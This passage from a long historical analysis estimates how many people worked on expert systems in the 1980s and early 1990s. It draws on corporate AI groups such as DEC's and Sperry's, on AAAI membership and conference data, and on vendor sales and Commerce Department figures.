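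DuPont looks even bigger when measured by its number of systems. Tom Peters, in a foreword to Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), credited it with an estimated 20 percent of the world's expert systems. If DuPont had about 200 then, the world had only about 1,000. In that total, each of DuPont's small systems would count as much as XCON, which had thousands of rules and needed constant attention, so DuPont's share of the world's expert-systems workforce must have been much lower than 20 percent.

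### Sperry, IBM and other companies

Walker (2023), in *Sperry Univac Pioneers Application of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls leading an AI effort at the computer maker Sperry from 1985. His Knowledge Systems Center had 16 members from different divisions, and their job was to persuade the rest of the company to try AI. The center paid for the first projects so that divisions wouldn't have to spend their own money. After two years, Sperry had more than 100 pilot projects, 50 projects for customers and 350 programmers learning on the pilots.

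The 350 people add more to the total than the central group of 16, even if they worked on AI only part of the time. If they joined at a steady rate over the two years and then spent half their time on AI, they did about 175 person-years of work, compared with about 32 for the central group. Little of this work was research, because Sperry aimed to apply tools that others had already developed.

Walker was writing more than thirty years later, and his dates are imprecise. He says Burroughs bought Sperry in late 1987 and ended the program, but the two companies merged in 1986. He also cites a press report that the merged company, Unisys, had added a new Texas Instruments machine to its line of "knowledge systems" products, so at least some of the business seems to have survived. His round numbers for pilots and programmers may be just as imprecise.

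IBM came to expert systems late. In 1984 it put Herb Schorr, a computer designer, in charge of AI projects across the company. Its first internal success was DEFT, which diagnosed faults in large disk drives. By the time Schorr spoke to Time, IBM had 50 systems running, and he expected the number to double each year for the next few years. The number of systems is a poor guide to the number of staff, because 50 systems like DuPont's could be the work of a handful of people, while 50 like XCON would need hundreds.

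TI also trained its own employees to use expert-system tools. Instructors at its Information Systems Center taught courses on Personal Consultant Plus, TI's own shell, but had switched to a product from Aion by early 1990. This comes from *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter that Paul Harmon edited. The employees who took these courses were not part of TI's Lisp-machine unit, so the vendor totals don't include them, and Harmon doesn't say how many there were.

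For many other large companies, the best evidence of an AI group is that the company was hiring. *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) names 38 companies that were recruiting AI staff. They include Boeing, Lockheed, General Motors and the oil-services company Schlumberger, as well as DEC, IBM, Sperry and TI. A company could be on the list whether it wanted one person or fifty.

The list is also incomplete. Ford and DuPont are missing, although Mahler had already started his group at DuPont. FMC, a maker of machinery and weapons, is missing too, even though the same directory has an entry on its military AI work. The list includes no banks, insurers or brokerages, but Cutter Information Corp. estimated that finance accounted for 18 percent of expert-system use by early 1990. These gaps suggest that the directory covered electronics and aerospace companies better than other employers.

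American Express appears often in accounts of the period, mostly because of its credit-authorization system. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), the Los Angeles Times' review of Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii's book, cited it as an example of AI changing how major corporations worked. But the system's fame doesn't show how large American Express's own AI staff was, because an outside company, Inference, built the first prototype.

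The names of units at other financial and telephone companies are easier to find than the units' sizes. NYNEX, a regional telephone company, had an Expert Systems Laboratory in 1991, with applications in network planning and maintenance. Robert Flast, a former vice-president of strategic technology at American Express, ran a unit at Metropolitan Life that promoted new technologies in general, so it would probably be wrong to count everyone in it as AI staff, even though he sat on a panel about expert systems.

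#### Customers who took the work in-house

Some in-house jobs appeared as vendors' sales fell. At the 2018 meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum, Brad Allen of Inference said that early customers tried the technology, then decided it was too expensive or chose to do the work themselves. The moderator, Burton Grad, cited Schlumberger as a company that had started building its own systems. The total workforce may therefore have shrunk less in the late 1980s than the vendors' payrolls did.

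The newsletter gives some support for this. Harmon wrote in early 1990 that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, while the number of vendors had fallen. He expected 1990 to be a good year and the next two to be better. But in 2018 he told the museum's meeting that the idea of every company running several expert systems "hasn't panned out". The companies he spoke to in 1990 may well have been expanding, but he was wrong to expect most others to follow them.

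### The US Army and other agencies

The largest in-house AI group in the federal government belonged to the Army. The US Department of Commerce put its size at "several hundred people" in its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994). One of the group's projects, Blacksmith, was meant to help planners simulate how a change in policy would affect the Army's forces around the world. The Navy and the Air Force set up groups later. NASA, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration, the National Library of Medicine and the FBI also had AI groups.

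This figure is for 1994, after many of the original vendors had gone, and the group may have been smaller or larger in 1988. The Department of Commerce used "AI" to cover neural networks, robotics and speech recognition as well as expert systems. It admitted that statistics on the government's use of AI were partial and that nobody had a system for collecting them. "Several hundred" is probably an official's rough impression, though that size is plausible for a group the department called the largest "by far".

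The table brings together the staff numbers for in-house groups. Only three of its seven rows give a group's size precisely.

| Employer and group | Date | People | Who they were | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC, offshoot of the XCON group | Early 1980s | 4 | AI professionals | Good |
| DEC, AI Technology Group | About 1984 | 6 | AI professionals with graduate degrees | Good |
| DEC, AI Technology Center | February 1988 | Over 400 | Everyone moving in, including marketing staff | Good, but with no split |
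| Sperry, Knowledge Systems Center | 1985–87 | 16 | Central staff | Fair: one person's memory |
| Sperry, other divisions | 1985–87 | 350 | Programmers in training | Fair for trainees, weak for staff |
| DuPont | 1991 | Over 2,000 | Employees involved in some way | Weak as a staff count |
| US Army | 1994 | Several hundred | Members of its AI group | Fair: no exact number |

### How much the Fortune 500 claim proves

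Estimates of how many big companies had adopted AI may not be a reliable way to fill the gaps in the table. The Department of Commerce estimated that 70 to 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or 350 to 400 of them, used AI "to varying degrees". If each had a group the size of Sperry's central one, those groups would have employed 5,600 to 6,400 people.

That calculation wrongly assumes that every company using AI had an AI group. Campbell Soup, for example, had TI's help in developing a system to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilize canned food, according to exhibit text in the Computer History Museum's collection. The company needed somebody who understood the cookers, and perhaps somebody to keep the program up to date, but not a department of knowledge engineers.

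Claims that count companies "using or developing" expert systems are even weaker, because a company with a single unfinished prototype qualifies. One reviewer of *The Rise of the Expert Company* asked why so many systems remained "fascinating demonstrators" and never became working tools. A demonstrator might occupy two people for a summer. A company could also buy a shell for a few hundred dollars, let a programmer try it, and truthfully tell a surveyor that it was developing an expert system.

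The same adoption rate could therefore reflect very different numbers of workers. If 375 companies used AI and each devoted the equivalent of half a person to it, the total would be about 190 people. With 20 people each, it would be 7,500.

The percentage itself is also somewhat doubtful. The Department of Commerce does not explain in its summary how it arrived at 70 to 80 percent. It surveyed AI companies and universities, and 34 companies and 22 universities answered its question about America's standing in the field. The AI companies knew their own customers, but they weren't a sample of the Fortune 500, and they stood to benefit from the idea that nearly everyone was buying. The figure is still useful as a rough ceiling on how many of these large companies could have had an AI group.

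### Typical size and number of groups

An ordinary in-house group probably had between 5 and 20 full-time people. The lower end is close to DEC's early groups of four and six people, and the upper end is a little above Sperry's central group. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two companies, both of which made computers and probably found it easier than most to hire programmers. The range excludes employees who built systems part time and exceptionally large organizations such as DEC's center.

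There were at least about 50 groups. The 1986 directory lists 38 names, but Bell Labs was part of AT&T and three others were European companies, which leaves 34 American employers. DuPont, FMC, American Express, NYNEX and Metropolitan Life bring the number to 39, and the eight federal groups bring it to 47. A few of these employers may have hired AI specialists without putting them in a group, but the directory missed more groups than that in finance, which it covered poorly.

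A reasonable upper limit is 200, about half the number of companies that the Department of Commerce thought were using AI. As another check, Cutter Information Corp. estimated in early 1990 that several hundred mid-sized to large expert systems were in use in the United States, along with several thousand smaller ones. The bigger systems would have needed regular upkeep. If there were 300 to 600 of them, and employers that had any averaged three each, 100 to 200 employers were running them. However, Harmon called his own method "less than scientific" and admitted that his past numbers had usually been a little high.

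The estimate for the late 1980s uses an average of 10 people for the ordinary groups. It adds the exceptional cases separately.

| Part of the in-house workforce | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 500 | 2,000 | 50 or 200 groups of 10 people |
| DEC | 400 | 450 | The 1988 figure, with an allowance for staff elsewhere |
| US Army | 100 | 400 | The 1994 figure, with room for growth since 1988 |
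| Other large centers | 0 | 1,000 | None, or ten centers with 100 extra people each |
| DuPont's part-time builders | 10 | 75 | Full-time equivalents |
| **Total, rounded** | **1,000** | **3,900** | |

The row for other large centers is a guess, but it is included because IBM and the big aerospace companies had the money and the motive to build something on DEC's scale. A few payroll records from those companies would improve the estimate more than additional magazine articles would. The total also leaves out part-time builders at companies other than DuPont. If ten more companies had each trained 300 people who spent 5 percent of their time on this work, they would add 150 full-time equivalents.

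#### The effect of writing up the successes

Most of this evidence comes from successful programs. Mockler chose his panelists from the best-known and most successful efforts in the country. *The Rise of the Expert Company*, by Feigenbaum and his co-authors, has the same slant, and one reviewer praised it for adding to the stock of examples of expert systems "paying their way in grand style". A group that spent two years on a prototype and then disbanded was unlikely to appear in either source.

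This makes the typical group look too large and the number of groups look too small. Suppose 20 successful groups had 40 people each and 80 other groups had 5 each. Together, the 100 groups would employ 1,200 people, or 12 per group. If writers covered half of the successful groups but only one in twenty of the others, readers would learn of 14 groups with 420 people, or 30 per group.

In this example, adding up the published groups would miss almost two-thirds of the workforce. Someone who knew from another source that there were 100 groups and multiplied that by the published average would get 3,000 people, two and a half times too many. Anyone who treats DEC as typical and uses the Fortune 500 claim for the number of companies is more likely to overcount than undercount.

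Success also affects how long a group appears to have lasted. DEC could still write about its configuration systems after ten years, while Sperry's program was only about two years old when, by Walker's account, its new owner cut its funding. Multiplying even a correct 1988 headcount by the length of the boom would give too many person-years, because many of the groups counted had started late or would soon close.

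## Membership rolls, conference attendance and directories

The estimates for in-house groups depend heavily on a few employers. The best check that doesn't rely on payrolls is the membership of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. It had roughly 14,000 to 16,000 members at its peak in about 1988, and perhaps 3,400 to 8,800 of them worked for American companies. The main vendors and in-house groups together had an estimated 2,400 to 6,600 people in the late 1980s. The two ranges overlap, but this supports the estimates less than it seems to, because many members did not work in AI and many AI workers never joined.

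### Membership from 1984 to 1996

AAAI began in 1979, and about 1,000 people came to its first conference the next year. At the annual meeting in August 1984, Bruce Buchanan, one of the leaders of the MYCIN project, reported that membership had grown from 3,000 to 6,100 that year. AAAI (1985) published the minutes and also reported that membership rose from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first quarter of 1985. In mid-1984 the society already had more than four times as many members as the main vendors had employees.

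The peak came later, and the society's accounts give a rough idea of its size. AAAI counted each annual fee as income month by month and listed the rest as "unearned". If members renewed evenly throughout the year, the average member had six months left at any time, so unearned fees equaled half a year's dues. That gives

members ≈ 2 × unearned fees ÷ average fee.

At the end of 1987, AAAI had $166,481 in unearned fees. Regular members paid $25 a year, students $15 and libraries $50, so the average fee was probably between $22 and $25. The formula gives 13,300 to 15,100 members. As a check, AAAI made a gross profit of $319,208 on memberships in 1987, which would require at least 12,800 to 14,500 members at the same average fee.

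The society's 1989 accounts imply that unearned fees were about $179,000 at the start of the year, which corresponds to 14,300 to 16,300 members. This membership estimate is too high if many people joined around the summer conference, because they would still have had more than six months of membership left in December.

In January 1989 the AAAI council noted a downward trend in membership and raised the dues to $40 for regular members and $20 for students, according to AAAI (1989). The increase may have driven away some people with only a casual interest. In late 1990 AAAI put its membership at about 13,000 worldwide. A few months later, AAAI (1991) wrote of serving "over 12,000 individuals", which may not mean the same thing as members.

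The AAAI council heard in March 1993 that membership had fallen over the previous two years. AAAI (1993) also reported $446,031 in membership revenue for 1992, which suggests about 11,000 members if they paid an average of $40. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson writes in his history of AI that membership had leveled off at 4,000 to 5,000 by 1996.

| Date | Members | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1984 growth | 3,000 | Reported by AAAI |
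| August 1984 | 6,100 | Reported by AAAI |
| Start of 1985 | 7,492 | Reported by AAAI |
| End of March 1985 | 8,651 | Reported by AAAI |
| End of 1987 | 13,300–15,100 | Estimated from unearned fees |
| End of 1988 | 14,300–16,300 | Estimated from unearned fees |
| Late 1990 | About 13,000 | Reported by AAAI |
| 1992 | About 11,000 | Estimated from revenue |
| 1996 | 4,000–5,000 | Nilsson |

AAAI membership was slow to fall after the industry got into trouble. LMI went bankrupt in April 1987, but AAAI probably kept growing for at least another year, and it lost more members after 1992 than before. Some of the later growth may have come from in-house groups, which were still hiring while the hardware vendors shrank, but it could equally have come from students or from people who kept paying $25 a year after leaving the field.

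### Conference attendance and exhibitors

The main AI meeting of 1985 was the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Los Angeles. AAAI ran the tutorials and exhibits there and did not hold a national conference that year. IJCAI's organizers planned to cap attendance at 5,000.

Stone (1987), in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, reports that about 5,100 people attended AAAI's 1986 conference and that the international conference had drawn about the same number. Stone dates the international conference to 1987 but must mean 1985, because the article came out in March 1987, months before that year's conference.

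In 1988, 5,588 people paid to attend the AAAI conference in Minnesota. Another 1,731 came as exhibitors' staff and 185 as press, for a total of about 7,500. That total is almost 50 percent higher than Stone's figure of 5,100 for two years earlier, while paid attendance is less than 10 percent higher. Stone doesn't specify who is included in the 5,100, so even the smaller increase is uncertain.

*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the peak in combined attendance at AI conferences in 1986. AAAI's own meeting could still have grown slightly after that while others shrank.

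According to the society's accounts, tutorials, which taught newcomers the basics, made a gross profit of $594,434 in 1987 but only $326,072 at the 1989 international conference. Exhibits made about $380,000 in each year. These figures suggest that fewer people were entering the field by 1989, although vendors were still willing to pay for booths. By 1992 the profit on exhibits had dropped to $11,093, and the council heard that industry had turned to other areas.

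The first trade show, in 1980, had about 16 companies in one room at Stanford, according to a recollection by the conference chairman, Marty Tenenbaum, that accompanies Reddy (2005), *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*. Stone counted 110 exhibitors in 1986, and AAAI listed 96 vendors in 1988. Not every exhibitor sold AI, though. In a notice on the electronic mailing list AIList (1986), AAAI invited universities and nonprofit laboratories to exhibit at the 1987 conference.

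The exhibitor lists help estimate employment at the small firms missing from the payroll figures. The vendor table covers 19 named companies, one of which had closed by 1988. Even if the other 18 all exhibited that year, 78 exhibitors were not in the table. If half of these were small AI firms with 15 employees each, they would add nearly 600 people to the vendor total.

Counting the exhibitors' staff would be a mistake, because large computer makers probably sent many of them, including salespeople who sold ordinary workstations for the rest of the year. Exhibitors sent an average of 18 people each, which is a lot for a firm like Gold Hill that had 85 employees at its height.

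### How many members worked in industry

AAAI surveyed a sample of its members in 1990, but the council's minutes mention only that they wanted more industrial and practical involvement in the society's programs. The closest thing to a breakdown by employer is AAAI's profile of the people who attended the 1988 conference:

| Type of organization | Share of attendees |
|---|---|
| Research, education and consulting | 43% |
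| Manufacturing and computer hardware | 9.3% |
| Government | 6.7% |
| Transportation and communications | 5.4% |
| Manufacturing and computer software | 4.1% |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 4% |
| Data services | 3.9% |
| Other | 11% |
| No answer | About 13% |

The five clearly commercial categories add up to 26.7 percent of attendees, or 31 percent of those who answered. This probably understates the industrial share, because the largest category groups consultants with professors and may also include scientists at corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs. On a separate question about occupation, 5.7 percent said they were consultants. Adding them and everyone under "other" raises the industrial share to 50 percent of those who answered. If a quarter of the remaining people in research and education also worked for companies, the share would be about 60 percent.

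AAAI also had foreign members. Ten of its first 74 fellows (about 14 percent), whom it honored in 1990 for distinguished work, were based outside the United States. Fellows were not typical members, so the estimate uses a range of 10 to 20 percent for the foreign share of all members.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the end of 1988 | 14,300 | 16,300 |
| Share in the United States | 80% | 90% |
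| Share working in industry | 30% | 60% |
| **Industrial members in the United States, rounded** | **3,400** | **8,800** |

The weakest step is treating conference attendees as typical members. Companies could pay for travel more easily than students could, so industry's share of the membership may have been smaller than its share of the audience. But engineers who joined mainly for the magazine might never have gone to a conference, which would have the opposite effect.

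#### Why membership is neither a ceiling nor a floor

Anyone willing to pay the dues could presumably become a member, including investors looking for companies to back and managers curious about the excitement. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, credits the expert-systems boom with increasing conference attendance and bringing in substantial income. Such interest could grow much faster than employment. Only 23 percent of members voted in the 1984 election, so most seem to have had little to do with running the society.

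Many people who worked on expert systems, such as XCON's first maintainers at DEC and the part-time builders at DuPont, had little reason to join AAAI because AI wasn't their profession. AAAI changed the format of its conference for 1986 partly because people who worked on applications complained that the technical sessions were too arcane. When it started a separate conference for working applications in 1989, 495 people came.

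To get from industrial members to workers, one needs two more numbers: the share of those members who worked on AI, and the share of AI workers who belonged to AAAI. Then

AI workers = industrial members × share working on AI ÷ share of AI workers who joined.

Suppose the society had 5,000 industrial members and half of them, 2,500, worked on AI. If half of all AI workers belonged to the society, the workforce was 5,000. If three-quarters belonged, it was about 3,300, and if only a quarter did, it was 10,000. There is no good measurement of either share, so even a fairly accurate membership count gives only a loose estimate of the workforce.

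### The 1986 directory as a sample

*Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence*, the directory that also listed companies recruiting AI staff, names individuals but may not be a better source. Its compiler, Alan Kemoff, invited readers to nominate people for later editions by photocopying and mailing in forms from the back of the book. The index has about 400 names, with a code for each person's specialty. Patrick Winston of MIT appears twice, under slightly different versions of his name.

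Only about 90 of the 400 have the code for expert systems. The rest worked on subjects such as vision, robotics, language and parallel computers, or appear under general AI research. The code leaves out some people who mattered to the expert-systems business, such as Russell Noftsker of Symbolics, who are listed under other headings.

Of the first 15 people profiled in the directory, nine worked mainly at a university, one at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, and five in business. One of those five was a lawyer who represented AI companies. Bruce Buchanan, listed in the directory as a Stanford professor, had also helped found Teknowledge and still consulted there. Counting him, six of the 15 had a company connection.

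One-third of 400 is about 130 people, which is too few to be the whole industry, since IntelliCorp and Teknowledge alone had more employees than that by the beginning of 1985. One-third is also an unreliable estimate of the share for the whole directory, because these 15 entries come from a section on general research and tools, and the expert-systems section probably has more people from companies.

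Five of the 15 were at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, which suggests that some names came from university departments' staff lists. A department could get a dozen people into the book by sending in its brochure, while a bank's knowledge engineers would be missing unless somebody nominated them.

AAAI's own directory was also incomplete, because the first edition left out every member who had not given permission by October 1984. Some of them later asked why they weren't in it. The society also warned members in 1985 that people posing as its staff were asking for confidential information about salaries, careers and company structure. Employers were competing for scarce specialists, so some members may have preferred to stay off a public list.

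### Treating every member as a knowledge engineer

In *Motivation Norms of Knowledge Engineers Compared to Those of Software Engineers*, Couger and McIntyre (1987) surveyed AAAI members about their jobs and their need for personal growth at work. They called these members knowledge engineers and compared them with software engineers on 16 variables. The two groups were quite similar, and both had a high need for growth.

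The membership was a convenient sample, but counting every member as a knowledge engineer would badly inflate the total. In the 1988 conference profile, engineers, programmers, analysts, project leaders and consultants together made up about 40 percent of attendees. Even if all of them had been knowledge engineers, the same share of 15,000 members would be only 6,000. Many must have done other work, such as designing Lisp machines or programming robots.

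If many of the members who answered the survey were ordinary programmers with an interest in AI, they would resemble software engineers anyway. The result fits the idea that much expert-systems work was like other software development, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

### Comparison with the payrolls

Attendance at the 1988 conference provides a rough check on the lowest payroll estimates. If 30 to 60 percent of the paying attendees worked in industry, that is about 1,700 to 3,400 people. Adding the exhibitors' staff brings the total to 3,400 to 5,100, most of them presumably from companies. The low payroll estimate for the entire American workforce at the main vendors and in-house groups is only 2,400.

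That suggests 2,400 is too low but doesn't rule it out. Some attendees were foreign, and many of the others came to learn whether AI was worth their company's time. AAAI filled 4,300 tutorial seats at the meeting, although one person could take several. But the payroll estimates include secretaries, salespeople and factory workers, few of whom would have paid to join a scientific society. The membership and attendance figures fit the upper half of the payroll range somewhat better than the lower half.

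Membership figures are more useful for judging claims of a much larger workforce. If the United States had 30,000 full-time AI workers in industry, and two-thirds of 5,000 industrial AAAI members were among them, only about one in nine of those workers belonged to the association, even though membership cost $25 a year. That share seems too low for people whose main job was AI, though it might even be too high for people who built systems part-time, like those at DuPont.

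## From sales and separate counts to a total for the industry

The expert-systems industry probably did about 50,000 person-years of work worldwide from 1980 to 1993, roughly three-quarters of it in the United States. At the peak, around 1988, about 5,900 people worked in the industry worldwide, including 4,400 in the United States. The worldwide totals are the sum of the estimates for vendors and in-house groups, scaled up to include other countries. The range is wide, from 27,000 to 92,000 person-years, mainly because there is little evidence on in-house groups.

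A quick way to estimate the number of workers is to divide the industry's total sales by sales per employee. But for 1990 this can give anything from about 1,000 to 16,000 people, depending on which estimate of total sales one uses and which company's sales per employee.

### Forecasts and actual sales

In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual sales at around $400 million. Her source is a *Wall Street Journal* article from July 1990, so the figure can't be a final result for that year. She doesn't say whether it includes hardware or the sales of foreign companies.

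The forecasters assumed that a very small market would keep growing very fast. INPUT estimated that customers bought $65 million of AI software and services in 1984, and expected them to buy $115 million in 1985 and $885 million in 1990. Sales would have had to grow about 50 percent a year from 1985 to 1990 to match that forecast, but only 28 percent a year to reach $400 million. INPUT's figures left out most specialized hardware, so if the $400 million included Lisp machines, the software market grew even more slowly.

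Treating a forecast of sales as actual sales would make an estimate of the workforce badly wrong. At $100,000 of sales per employee, a $12 billion market would employ 120,000 people and a $2 billion market 20,000, but sales of $400 million would support only 4,000.

### Sales per employee

The choice of sales-per-employee ratio matters almost as much. IntelliCorp had sales of $2.08 million in the fiscal year ending in June 1984 and 83 employees at the end of that year, or about $25,000 per employee. Dividing $400 million by $25,000 gives 16,000 people. The same calculation with AICorp's figures gives 6,000.

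| Company and period | Sales | Employees | Sales per employee | People implied by $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp, fiscal 1984 | $2.08 million | 83 | $25,000 | 16,000 |
| Teknowledge, fiscal 1984 | $2.25 million | 90 | $25,000 | 16,000 |
| Intelligent Business Systems, 1984 | $1 million | 26 | $38,000 | 10,400 |
| Cognitive Systems, fiscal 1984 | $1 million | 23 | $43,000 | 9,200 |
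| AICorp, fiscal 1984 | $4 million | 60 | $67,000 | 6,000 |
| IntelliCorp, 1985 | $9 million | 94 | $96,000 | 4,200 |
| Gensym, about 1999 | $35 million | 250 | $140,000 | 2,900 |

INPUT estimated the 1984 sales figures, except for IntelliCorp's, which the company reported. IntelliCorp's sales per employee almost quadrupled in about a year, so its 1984 ratio isn't typical of a stable business.

In fiscal 1984 IntelliCorp lost $2.17 million before tax. It therefore spent about $4.25 million, more than twice its sales, and investors covered the difference. Applying its ratio to the whole industry in 1990 assumes that every vendor still relied on investors' money for most of its spending.

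The company was also growing so fast that its year-end headcount was well above its average for the year. If it hired steadily, the average was about 50, which gives $42,000 in sales and $85,000 in spending per person.

Spending is a better guide to staff than sales, because it includes wages that investors paid:

staff = (sales + losses) ÷ cost per person.

The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reviewed the 1988 to 1993 accounts of four publicly held AI vendors. Together they lost $106 million, or 22 percent of their $473 million in revenue. If the whole industry had lost money at that rate on sales of $400 million, it would have spent about $490 million. At $100,000 to $150,000 per employee, that is enough for 3,300 to 4,900 people.

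AICorp's ratio was higher than IntelliCorp's in 1984 because its main product had been on sale since 1981. By early 1985 customers had installed it at more than 260 sites. The company could sell another copy for $69,500 without hiring anyone to write it, although some customers paid extra for help adapting it to their own vocabulary.

#### Why hardware needs its own ratio

A company that sold Lisp machines paid much of its revenue to suppliers of chips, disks and screens, so it needed higher sales to support each employee. Symbolics had sales of $81.1 million in fiscal 1988, or about $180,000 per person if it had 450 employees. LMI's sales were only $10 million in 1984, or about $59,000 for each of the 170 people it employed the next year, but venture capital was also funding the company.

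If half of the $400 million came from hardware, that half would support about 1,100 employees at $180,000 per person. The other half would support 1,400 to 2,100 at the ratios for Gensym and for IntelliCorp in 1985. The total of 2,500 to 3,200 is far below 16,000 and much closer to the payroll estimate of 1,400 to 2,700 for the main vendors in mid-1988.

Hardware sales can also be counted twice. In 1985 TI signed a three-year contract to sell Sperry $42 million of Lisp machines, which Sperry made part of its own product line. Adding the two companies' sales and dividing by a typical figure for sales per employee would count the people who built those machines twice.

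### The Commerce Department's split between vendors and users

Sales figures leave out in-house groups, which built systems for their own companies. The Commerce Department's assessment, released in August 1994, also estimated what companies spent on building their own systems. Charles (1995) reported in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* that the information came from surveys of the public and private sectors.

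The companies that responded had combined revenue of just over $224 million from 1989 to 1992, an average of $56 million a year. All vendors took in slightly over $200 million in 1993, more than double their 1988 revenue. If that growth was steady, the respondents accounted for a little over a third of vendor revenue in those four years, which is a fair sample but leaves plenty of room for error.

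The department estimated the North American market for knowledge-based systems, its term for expert systems, at $350 million in 1993. Corporations developed $171 million worth of systems internally, and vendors collected $150 million in sales and license fees. Off-the-shelf systems and AI components inside other products made up about $30 million more.

This split gives a simple way to get from vendors to in-house staff:

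in-house staff = vendor staff × (171 ÷ 150) = vendor staff × 1.14.

The calculation should exclude hardware makers because the department defined AI as software. The main software vendors had an estimated 930 to 1,710 employees in 1988, so corporations would have had 1,060 to 1,950 people building their own systems. That range falls within the separate estimate of 1,000 to 3,900 for all in-house groups. Government groups would be additional to this range, since the $171 million covers only corporations.

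The calculation assumes that a dollar of vendor sales supported as many people as a dollar of in-house spending, but it probably supported more, because vendors spent more than they took in. Losses were about 5 percent of revenue for the survey's respondents and 22 percent for the four public companies. Correcting for a 22 percent loss would lower the in-house range to about 870 to 1,600.

It also assumes that the split was the same in 1988 as in 1993, and there is no evidence for or against this. An in-house budget might include the price of a shell, which would count the same money in both the corporate and the vendor figures.

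A broader comparison gives a higher estimate of in-house staff. Vendors took in about a third of the $600 million North American market for AI of all kinds, including neural networks and speech recognition. Organizations developed most of the rest internally, and the Department of Defense was a major developer. If there were two dollars of internal work for each dollar of sales, the software vendors' 930 to 1,710 employees would imply 1,860 to 3,420 in-house staff, some of whom would have worked on things other than expert systems.

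If vendor revenue was at most $100 million in 1988 and grew steadily to $200 million in 1993, it was about $140 million in 1990, about a third of Phillips's $400 million. Hardware, foreign companies and in-house spending could explain the difference, but there is no way to tell without a definition of the $400 million. Dividing $140 million by the two later ratios gives 1,000 to 1,500 people.

For 1988, the same method gives about 700 to 1,050 employees at software vendors, which overlaps only with the bottom of the payroll range. Some of the payroll estimates may be too high, or the department may have left out contract work for the military, which was the main business of Advanced Decision Systems.

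The expert-systems workforce was still substantial in 1993, well after the press began writing about an "AI winter". Sales of $150 million would support roughly 1,100 to 1,600 people at vendors. Spending of $171 million would pay for another 1,100 to 1,700 in corporations, at $100,000 to $150,000 each. The work therefore continued after the Lisp-machine makers collapsed, although much of it had moved to firms with different names and products.

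The department that made these estimates had little confidence in the available data. It concluded that "statistical tracking of AI is inadequate to develop informed policy options".

### Staff in Europe and Japan

The best evidence for Europe is INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986), a study of the market in four countries. In the summer of 1986 INPUT interviewed 127 users and contacted 52 vendors. It estimated that year's sales of AI software and services at $80 million, of which $40 million was in the United Kingdom, $29 million in West Germany, $9 million in France and $2 million in Italy. Its forecast for 1991 was as optimistic as the American ones, at $750 million in the detailed tables and over $800 million in the summary.

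INPUT profiled two British companies with very different sales per employee. Artificial Intelligence Ltd, which sold Xerox Lisp machines and software to run on them, had grown from six people to 40 in three years. It had sales of £3 million, or about $115,000 per employee at the exchange rate INPUT used. Much of that money must have gone to Xerox. Projects sponsored by the Alvey program, the British government's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, made up 40 percent of the company's business, down from about 60 percent.

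Systems Designers, a large software house, employed about 1,500 people and had sales of $55 million, or about $37,000 per employee. About 700 sites used its AI-related software, but it also did conventional computing work for banks, manufacturers and the military, so its total headcount, like TI's, is a poor count of AI staff.

Applying the two ratios to the $80 million gives 700 to 2,200 people at vendors in the four countries. The lower end is more likely, because some of the money paid for American products. Symbolics, for example, had about a tenth of its customers in Europe, and the engineers who designed those customers' machines are already counted in the American total.

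Japan adopted expert systems widely, but there is less evidence on staff. Mori's *Expert systems in business* describes the situation in about 1987 from inside the electronics company Hitachi. Business applications had first appeared at banks in 1985, and by 1987 a number of banks, insurers and retailers had built systems. Experienced knowledge engineers were "still rare", however, and computer makers, software houses and users were all trying to train more.

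Mori also wrote that Hitachi could develop and deliver an application in three to six months with the right tools. If two people worked on each system for that long, 100 systems would take only 50 to 100 person-years. Some specialized shells needed no computer specialist. A fairly small workforce could therefore have built a long list of Japanese systems, as happened at DuPont.

Later evidence is mostly about how readily companies used the technology. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum 1993) reports on a panel's visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992. In February 1994 the Stanford University News Service quoted Feigenbaum as saying that Japanese companies "just do it without endless analysis and discussion". One of them, Sekisui, estimated its savings at about $8 million a year. Like XCON's savings at DEC, this figure is a poor guide to the number of staff, because a few people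 can maintain a system that saves a great deal of money.

The only way to include every country is to scale up from the United States. The Commerce Department put the world AI market at $900 million in 1993 and North America's part at $600 million, which leaves $300 million, or half the North American figure, for the rest of the world. But American vendors exported 20 to 30 percent of their sales, or roughly $40 million to $60 million. Subtracting those exports leaves $240 million to $260 million, about 0.4 times the North American figure.

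INPUT's numbers for 1986 give a similar ratio. Its European total of $80 million was 0.4 times the $200 million it had forecast for the American market that year. The ratio excludes Japan, and the American forecast may have been too high.

The central estimate for foreign staff uses a ratio of 0.4. The high estimate uses 0.5, which makes no allowance for exports. The low estimate uses 0.3, because the Commerce Department thought America's lead was shrinking, so the foreign share was probably smaller in the 1980s than in 1993. All three estimates assume that foreign companies spent about as much per worker as American ones. The ratio applies only to software and in-house work, because the sales figures behind it mostly exclude Lisp machines.

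### Adding up the person-years

The sales-based figures and the AAAI membership figures cover the same people as the payrolls, so they serve only as checks. Adding them to the total would count most of the workforce two or three times. The total includes three American groups and an allowance for other countries.

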